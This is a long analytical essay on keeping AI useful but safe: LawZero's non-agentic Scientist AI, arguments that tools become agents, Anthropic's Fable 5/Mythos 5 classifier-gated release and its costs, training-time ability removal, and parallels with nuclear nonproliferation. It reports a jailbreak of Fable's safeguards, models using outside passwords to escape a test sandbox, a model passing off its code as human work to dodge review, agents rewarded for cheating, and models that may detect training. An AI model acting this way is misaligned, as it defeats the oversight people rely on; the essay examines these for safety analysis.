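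Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because causing a serious disaster would take many false safety predictions that fit together, which almost never happens by accident. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing anything. These are arguments rather than measurements, and the theorem is reassuring only if both numbers are in fact small.

The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, hazards missing from the data, or agents people build around the predictor. The paper acknowledges that the system could hold beliefs it can't express in words, which would make hidden goals harder to find. The paper's method for separating facts from claims is still a list of requirements rather than a finished procedure.

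LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" in this design. The claim is plausible for hidden goals, because a predictor that lied about risks would also be less accurate. It doesn't apply to misuse, since a more accurate answer about a virus can be more dangerous if someone misuses it.

### What LawZero has produced

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for researchers, computing power and a Berlin office. According to Aguirre, companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so LawZero's budget is still small for an organisation that hopes to check their most advanced models.

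LawZero's output so far is mainly theory. Apart from the safety argument, it has published a non-technical overview and an experiment with existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently.

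LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether a Scientist AI predicts as well as ordinary models do, or whether its guardrail catches dangerous actions.

### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern argues that people will choose agents over tools because agents are both more useful and more intelligent.

Agents are more useful partly because they don't have to wait for people. If a trading firm's human supervisor accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. As the program improves, the supervisor holds it back more and catches fewer errors. People once improved the play of the chess programs they worked with, but Gwern says that by about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Customers also want results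 rather than advice, just as a driver using satellite navigation would rather not have to drive at all.

The case that agents will be more intelligent rests on how much a system learns by choosing what to do. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, to within 0.1% of the possible range. With randomly chosen doses, it would need about 1,000 tests. If it chose each dose based on the last result, it could halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten tests.

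Gwern finds this advantage throughout AI. Systems do better when they can choose which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, how to design a network and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from those records.

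He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to know when acting doesn't help.

However, many of these choices affect only the system's own computation. A program that examines part of a mammogram a second time does not become more dangerous by doing so, and AlphaGo could explore only Go positions. Developers can therefore get much of the advantage without letting a system act in the world.

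Gwern's argument is stronger in fields such as biology, where learning often requires real experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI could recommend the most informative experiment and people could carry it out. In the toxicity example, this approach would still take only ten tests, but the system would have to wait for people to run each one.

Scaffolding, or software built around a model, can also turn a capable answering system into an agent, as it did with chatbots. With a Scientist AI, the scaffolding would query how likely each possible action was to achieve a goal, then take the most likely one. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent this. Such an agent would be easier to inspect than today's because its goal would be in code that people can read, but a criminal could write a harmful goal as easily as a harmless one.

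An AI built only to answer questions could recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks an AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, the AI is one of the available resources, so the best plan might be to put it in charge.

### The shift to agents in 2025 and 2026

Gwern's prediction about demand has held up well. In March 2025, Aguirre noted that AI companies were putting vast resources into autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". By 2026 their customers were spending heavily on coding agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise says that companies build agents because users want them.

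The Bun rewrite gives an idea of what people would lose by insisting on tools. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and finished the whole project in 11 days, while three engineers would have needed a year. If a person had spent one minute approving each repair, the approvals alone would have taken 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A tool that only proposed repairs would therefore have been much slower than the agents but could still have saved most of the engineers' labour. If each repair had taken ten minutes to judge, however, the approvals would have required about half as many hours as the engineers' work.

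The evidence on learning is more mixed. Agents learn by trying things, but what they learn depends on the behavior that training rewards. Before the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's training runs had rewarded agents for cheating. This supports Bengio's view that rewarding a system for outcomes can give it aims nobody chose.

AI systems also remain tools where users need only an answer, as with AlphaFold and the systems that read mammograms. But general agents have begun to use specialised tools, as Claude did when it designed protein binders. This arrangement resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that a general agent coordinates them.

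### Regulation, liability and reliability

Aguirre wants caps and liability because he doesn't expect tools to win an unregulated race. Bengio also wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (November 2026).

Strict liability could make tools more competitive by making developers pay for the harm their agents do. Suppose an agent earns its developer $10 million a year more than a tool would, but has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would choose the tool. But a developer with only $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million a year and it would choose the agent. Liability therefore works poorly for catastrophes unless the law also requires enough insurance,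 and no insurer could cover human extinction.

LawZero argues that customers will pay for reliability, which it calls a core capability. Reliability is especially valuable in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If a guardrail caught nine in ten errors, the chance would rise to 90%.

This gives companies a reason to buy a guardrail, but not to give up agents. The guardrail would also weaken Gwern's argument about speed, because a machine can check an action much faster than a person. But a useful guardrail would have to understand the agent's work well enough to recognise harm. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and a guardrail might not have recognised them either.

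### The claim that full automation is inevitable

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, claim that full automation is inevitable because anyone who holds back will lose to someone who doesn't. They include Erdil and Barnett, who argued that most of AI's value will come from broad automation.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes more than a century of similar claims. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological transformation of humanity was coming, though nobody could yet predict how. By 1993 he was also arguing that competition would drive people to build superintelligence.

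Fisher and Severini object that such claims extend a trend in one technology, often computer chips, to history as a whole. They cite work suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Sceptics who rely on simple curves have also been wrong. In 2005, one expected internet use to level off at about 72% of people, but it has reached 92% in the United States.

They also argue that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that thinks someone will certainly build AGI has a strong reason to build it first.

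This history is a good reason to doubt confident predictions, but the argument about competition could be right even if every past forecast was wrong. That argument mainly shows that someone will want to build powerful agents, not that governments will let those agents take over every task or that regulation can't delay them by decades.

### Feasibility, lost benefits and competition

General AI that only answers is easy to build, and a chatbot without tools is already an example. Showing that such a system has no hidden goals is much harder. Researchers could begin by training two small models on the same documents, one by Bengio's method and the other in the usual way. If the first deceived people less often and predicted equally well, that would support his approach. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with larger models, because hidden goals might appear only in more capable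 systems.

The lost benefits would vary by field. Medicine might lose little at first, because clinical trials take most of the time and people can run the experiments a tool recommends. The loss would be much greater if Amodei is right about what a virtual biologist could do. Software companies would lose speed but could keep much of the labour savings. Society would have to give up a growth explosion, since that requires machines to do nearly all the work.

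Competition is the biggest problem for these proposals. A developer that keeps an answering system on its own servers can look for automated requests and cut off anyone using it to run an agent, but nobody can do this if the weights are open. For competition between countries, Aguirre argues that no government should want to win the race to AGI because AGI would take power from whoever built it. A government that agreed would have a selfish reason to hold back, but one that expected to control its AGI would not. LawZero's guardrail could survive competition more easily because it lets companies keep their agents, but safety would then depend on the guardrail catching the agents' dangerous actions.

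## One model sold in two versions: withholding dangerous abilities

Aguirre and Bengio want companies to stop before building powerful general agents, but the leading companies built them in 2026. These companies are trying to separate the benefits from the danger by selling most of a model's abilities to everyone and the most dangerous ones only to customers they have vetted.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

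In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone can use Fable 5. Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer safeguards, and at launch it was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software.

The main difference between the two versions is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity classifier starts with a simple detector that monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If the detector finds something suspicious, a second language model checks the conversation, and both results determine whether the request is blocked. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Other classifiers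 cover biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and *distillation*, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers.

Anthropic has since loosened the restrictions twice, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| | Version 5 (June) | Version 5.1 (September) | Version 5.2 (November) |
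|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, cybersecurity | Blocks finding flaws and writing attacks | Allows finding flaws, blocks writing attacks | About 60% fewer blocks than 5.1 |
| Fable, biology | Blocks almost everything | Allows most health and school questions, blocks research | About 40% fewer blocks than 5.1, still blocks most research |
| Who can use Mythos | Project Glasswing members | Vetted US organisations in security and life sciences | Members of two expanded vetting programmes |

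OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group has fuller access.

### What the model can do without its safeguards

Anthropic tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with the safeguards off. On a benchmark that measures how well models turn known browser flaws into working attacks, it completed 78% of the steps, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8. On another, which only requires reproducing known flaws, Mythos 5 scored 84% and Opus 4.8 scored 78%. So when a request to Fable is redirected to Opus, the user loses much of the model's skill at building attacks but little of its skill at reproducing known flaws.

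Anthropic found biology harder to judge. Its safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it. The higher one is for models that could replace the rare experts an attacker would otherwise need to make new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not reach the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thinks that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

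The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near the higher threshold came from a beneficial task. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all the plant disease specialists' teams, which suggests that the model made up for the expertise the generalists lacked. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken about 73 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show that plant disease specialists have lost their advantage, but Anthropic fears that an attacker would use the same ability that helped the generalists.

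### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it blocked all users.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It found that at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

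Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic has an interest in calling the bypass minor, though it says government testers also judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If the bypass was minor, the response was far out of proportion, since every user lost the whole model for almost three weeks. Nobody had an agreed way to tell a small bypass from a serious one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale that rates each bypass on four criteria: how much ability it unlocks, for how many tasks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

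Defenders lost access too. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco kept an earlier preview of Mythos, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. Fortune (2026) reported that the government then cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders before it cleared Fable. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because the government could approve its users by name.

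### What the safeguards cost

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but their effect varied widely between users. An accountant might never notice them, while a biologist lost nearly everything that made Fable better than Opus. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

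Wrongful blocks are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. If one cybersecurity request in 10,000 were malicious, a classifier that caught 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked 2% of harmless ones would block about 200 harmless requests for every malicious one it blocked. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

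In biology, even a perfectly understood request may not reveal the user's purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. In August Anthropic made its biology safeguards intervene about 85% less often, mostly by allowing questions about health and education. It kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

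This restriction holds back valuable medical research. In Jones's extinction model, longer lives account for most of the benefit that could justify a risky AI, so medical research is the last thing society would want to give up. Anthropic says nearly 50% of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, more than three times the typical rate. Biologists who use Fable get an Opus model for that work. Vetted biologists can use Mythos, so the restriction mainly affects those who are still waiting for approval or can't get it.

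The loss is much smaller for programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1 did far better than Fable 5, which scored 42.0%. Even so, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the interruptions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

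Customers also lost some privacy, because Anthropic decided to keep all Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It admitted that this could hurt its business if competitors didn't do the same, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In November it began letting some businesses store the conversations on their own cloud services, where Anthropic's software scans them.

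The safeguards also delayed the benefits. iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic had planned a wide release for February but spent four more months on protections.

Most of the disruption to ordinary users has proved temporary. Fable 5.1 cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60%, and Fable 5.2 cut them by about 60% again, which would leave roughly a sixth of the original number. The same calculation for biology leaves about a tenth. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured each reduction differently. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. If so, most of the early blocking added little safety, and better classifiers could recover much of the lost benefit. But some of the improvement came from a policy change that let the public use Fable to find software flaws.

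### What the safeguards stop

When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on the browser-attack benchmark, its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 exchanges. However, the model wasn't trying to hide what it was doing, whereas a human attacker would be.

Tests with people who did try to get past the safeguards were also encouraging. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test before launch. Anthropic aims to make breaking its safeguards so slow and expensive that it can notice an attacker before much damage occurs, but it doesn't claim that they are unbreakable.

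Outside testing has also been inconsistent. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that Anthropic for the first time left AISI out of testing before that model's release. AISI did test the model behind version 5.2.

Nobody has published a count of real attacks that the safeguards prevented. Amodei says Anthropic has blocked suspected attempts to use its models for biological weapons, but that doesn't show how far the attempts would have got otherwise.

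Even when a classifier works, an attacker can still get as much help as the fallback model will give, and that model has narrower safeguards of its own. The level of help can rise when a newer model becomes the fallback. Fable 5 originally sent biology requests to Opus 4.8 but now sends them to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic has kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity requests.

The ability stays in the model, which is why GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, could take over AISI's simulated network. The public version would presumably refuse to try, but only while its safeguards hold and OpenAI controls the weights.

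### Removing the ability during training

Developers can keep a model from revealing dangerous information by leaving that information out of its training data. Evo 2's developers did this with genomes. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did it with language models, filtering out text related to biological threats and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

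The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models given existing protections after training. Still, by a standard estimate of the computation required, one high-end AI chip could do this retraining in about nine hours. The result is therefore reassuring about amateurs with modest budgets, but less so about governments, which could spend thousands of times as much.

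A more basic weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An agent with internet access can look up much of what its developers left out, so filtering works best when the knowledge is hard to find.

Filtering also depends on labelling an enormous number of documents correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) describes a method meant to make labelling mistakes less harmful. During training, text labelled as being about a chosen subject changes only a reserved set of parameters, which the developers delete at the end. When some labels were wrong, this method removed knowledge of biology from small models trained on Wikipedia with less damage to their knowledge of other subjects than filtering caused. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as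 it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

In principle, a company could use this technique to sell two different models, deleting the reserved parameters from the public version and keeping them in the one for vetted customers. A thief who stole the public version would then get much less than one who stole Fable's weights, which are also Mythos's. No company has shown that this works in a leading model.

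Hacking is probably harder to remove than knowledge of biology because it draws on the same skills as programming. But Anthropic tried holding back a different advanced skill when it trained version 5.2, limiting the model's progress at certain kinds of AI research, such as designing better language models. Anthropic says the model is about as good at that work as the earlier Opus 5.5, and that its general coding ability did not suffer. If outsiders confirm this, it would be important evidence that developers can limit one advanced skill without damaging related ones. It would also be relevant to the fear that automated AI research could produce runaway improvement.

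Removing an ability during training takes it away from trusted users too, a drawback that classifiers avoid. Mozilla, for example, has used successive versions of Claude to find flaws in its Firefox browser, which it could not have done if the models had never learned to find them. One of its engineers says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 found.

### Theft, copying and the open-weight lag

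Classifiers run alongside a model, so anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Anthropic thought a highly capable government that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe such governments were making this a priority.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without a break-in. Amodei worries that the copy would have the dangerous abilities but none of the safeguards. Anthropic says the defences in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If a distiller needs a fixed amount of data, copying the model would take 10 to 100 times as much effort, which might stop a small company but only slow a large one.

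Other developers can also catch up through their own research. Anthropic released its first Mythos model to selected defenders in April 2026. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models on cyber tasks in 2025. If open-weight models follow Mythos at the same lag, they would reach similar abilities between October 2026 and February 2027, and no company could then restrict who used them.

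Withholding therefore gives defenders some months before attackers have anything as capable. In software that can do a lot of good, since defenders can use the restricted model to find and repair flaws in the meantime. The Mozilla engineer says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But Mythos 5.2 still found flaws that earlier versions had missed, so defenders need the head start again with every new model. Organisations that are slow to install repairs get little from it.

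A few months help much less in biology. Nothing protects people from a new virus as quickly as a software update protects computers, and expanding vaccine production and disease surveillance takes years. If open-weight models reach Mythos's level in biology, society will have to rely on physical controls such as DNA screening.

### When no user asks for the harm

Access rules control who can make a request, but they do little to stop a model from doing something dangerous on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so ordinary and vetted customers share this risk.

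Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened test environment, and most of the tasks were impossible to complete without breaking out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

That is a large improvement, and it didn't require Anthropic to restrict anyone's access. The result may overstate the progress, though, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real work.

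Anthropic's own staff also use its models, often before anyone else. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes a case in which the model tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. Restricting which customers may use Mythos can't prevent that, but monitoring and limits on what the model can access inside the company might.

### Who keeps the full version

Restricted release leaves the dangerous abilities with the developer, the customers it approves and any government that can influence whom it approves. Anthropic at first opened Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and it designed its programme for biologists with the US government. Restricting access lowers the risk of misuse by strangers but raises the risk that a few people will hold too much power. If the model can find security flaws that nobody else can, the people allowed to use it can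 attack as well as defend.

Withholding abilities also gives developers some influence over their competitors. Fable 5's safeguards cover requests to help build frontier AI, because Anthropic fears speeding up companies with weaker protections. Anthropic also competes with those companies. It first planned to make Fable less effective at such work without telling users, affecting an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced secret interventions of this kind. Two days after the launch, Anthropic switched to openly routing these requests to an Opus model.

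A company can spread some of the benefit without giving more people full access. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code for flaws, and business customers can buy it without joining the vetting programme. They get a list of problems to fix rather than a model that will follow any instruction. This suits defenders, who mostly need to check their own software. But much of the world's software is public, so an attacker could submit a copy of a program that other people use. To stop this, Anthropic would have to notice that the customer was looking for flaws with no intention of fixing them.

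## Nuclear power and recombinant DNA: two earlier attempts at separation

Before AI companies, governments and biologists also tried to offer the useful part of a technology while holding back the dangerous part. Since 1946 governments have tried to spread nuclear power without spreading nuclear weapons. In 1974 biologists halted some of their own experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Both attempts are old enough to show what people gave up to make the separation and how well it worked.

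### The steps that reactors and bombs share

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238. Only uranium-235, which makes up the other 0.7%, readily sustains a chain reaction. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need about 4% uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%.

Reactor fuel is much closer to a bomb than those percentages make it look. The last column below comes from the standard formula for enrichment work, for a plant whose final waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

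| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium that contains 1 kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural uranium) | 141 kg | 0% |
| 4% (power reactors) | 25 kg | 74% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 5 kg | 92% |
| 60% (Iran's most enriched uranium) | 1.7 kg | 98% |
| 90% (bombs) | 1.1 kg | 100% |

Most of the work consists of removing uranium-238, and most of that is gone by the time the uranium can fuel a reactor.

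A bomb can also be made from plutonium. In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, and *reprocessing* extracts it from the used fuel. A country may do this to reduce its nuclear waste or make new fuel. A large power reactor produces more than 200 kg of plutonium a year, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

A reactor alone provides neither highly enriched uranium nor separated plutonium. To get either, a country also needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American research institute, calls a "technical chokepoint to the bomb". So nuclear power and nuclear weapons can be separated if countries run reactors without owning those plants.

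### The plan of 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, looked for a way to stop other countries from building bombs without giving up atomic energy. Atomic Archive publishes the committee's text as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

The committee first considered banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. It unanimously rejected relying on inspection alone because peaceful and military work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to watch the staff as well as the instruments. Few good scientists would want such a job, and an agency that only inspected might not recognise a new method of making bomb material.

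It proposed instead to divide the work. An international authority would own and run everything dangerous: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, producing plutonium and studying atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest. According to Atomic Archive's chapter on this division, an activity counted as safe if it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intended. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors clearly qualified. Power reactors qualified only with special fuel and some supervision.

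The plan depended on uranium being both scarce and necessary for producing atomic energy. The committee wrote that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron" (Atomic Archive).

The separation would not have reduced the amount of electricity generated. But making fuel for the safe reactors required dangerous ones, which would generate about half of all atomic power. Countries would therefore have had to leave half of a promising industry to an international monopoly.

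The special fuel relied on *denaturing*, which means mixing a bomb material with another form of the same element that spoils it for weapons but not for reactors. Ordinary chemistry can't separate the two forms. In a press statement published with the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, corrected newspaper reports that denaturing could make atomic energy safe. They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build the necessary plant and purify enough material for a significant number of bombs. They warned that nobody should count on even one year if the country might already have such a plant.

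Denaturing has worked better for uranium than for plutonium. Denatured uranium, such as reactor fuel with 4% uranium-235, cannot explode like a bomb. But a country that already has centrifuges can enrich it to weapons grade with about a quarter of the work needed to start from natural uranium. The method largely failed for plutonium, since even plutonium from ordinary power reactors can be used in weapons.

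### Why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Baruch made the plan stricter by adding sanctions that no country could veto, and he let the United States keep its bombs until the system was in place. The Soviet Union proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

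A gentler plan might have failed too. In August 1945, seven months before the committee reported, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko, who said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

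The plan's technical basis also weakened. By the 1950s, geologists had found much more uranium than the committee expected, so controlling every mine was no longer practical.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered a different exchange, called Atoms for Peace. The United States would share some of its nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, would check that they kept this promise. Unlike the authority proposed in 1946, it would not own the dangerous plants.

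India's 1974 nuclear test showed how weak a promise of peaceful use could be. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, on the condition that India use them for peaceful purposes. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, exploded a nuclear device that May, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, turned the exchange into law. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear materials. In return, the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The five countries that had tested bombs before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. India never signed, so the treaty did not forbid its test.

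The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can come close to building a bomb without openly breaking the rules. To make this harder, suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's test and set conditions on exports. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or obtained stronger safeguards on them. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling this technology to any country that didn't already have it, but they could not agree.

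The United Arab Emirates shows how little a country may lose by doing without uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing. In 2009 it promised the United States that it would do neither, and it now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors that run on imported fuel. The drawback is that it depends on foreign suppliers, which a richer country with good relations can accept more easily than one that fears sanctions.

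### Whether civil programmes lead to weapons

Two political scientists reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether peaceful nuclear technology spreads nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced military threats. Even training scientists raised the likelihood. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

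In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) looked only at power reactors. He found 28 countries, including Japan and Sweden, that had built, started building or inherited them without ever pursuing a bomb. Of the 17 weapons programmes active after 1954, only five began after the country had started on nuclear power. Only Argentina's began with a power reactor already running, and historians doubt that Argentina wanted a bomb at all.

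The table shows how often countries began weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. A *country-year* is one country observed for one year. The counts in brackets follow from Miller's percentages.

| | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Without such a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% (1 start in 592 country-years) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |

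The alarming result in the second row rests on four cases, and countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After accounting for this, Miller found that they had about 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A strong industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Once they tried to build a bomb, countries with nuclear power were only slightly more likely to succeed than those without it (four of nine, compared with three of eight). That gap widens if North Korea counts as having had a power programme, which is debatable.

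With only 15 starts to study, Miller can rule out a very large effect more confidently than a moderate one. His result conflicts with Fuhrmann's less directly than the titles suggest, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor. Fuhrmann also includes research reactors and scientific training, which Miller leaves out, and India's plutonium came from a research reactor. It is also hard to tell cause from effect with agreements, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for help with peaceful technology.

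Together, the studies suggest that nuclear knowledge and research equipment make a bomb easier to build, while power stations add little to the risk. Miller gives two political reasons why power stations add so little. A power programme attracts inspectors and spies, who may notice a weapons programme alongside it. It also makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so sanctions could shut down many of the other programmes.

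Both restraints exist because governments worried about the danger and acted on it. Miller therefore calls the fear that reactors would spread bombs partly a "self-defeating prophecy". His evidence supports selling reactors with inspections and conditions, but shows little about what would happen without them.

Watching power programmes can also distract from secret weapons programmes. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq was acquiring enrichment technology instead, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a basic bomb. Israel and North Korea likewise built their bombs mainly in dedicated facilities that they tried to hide.

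### Iran and the record up to 2026

About 30 countries generate nuclear power, but only nine have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. However, the controls mostly limited newcomers. Summerscales counts well over 50,000 weapons in the Cold War arms race, and the United States and the Soviet Union built most of them. Keeping civil and military technology apart did not remove the danger of a war between these two countries, which could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

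Iran is the hardest current test of the treaty's exchange. It is a member and says its programme is peaceful, though the IAEA believes it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67%, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg at that level, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

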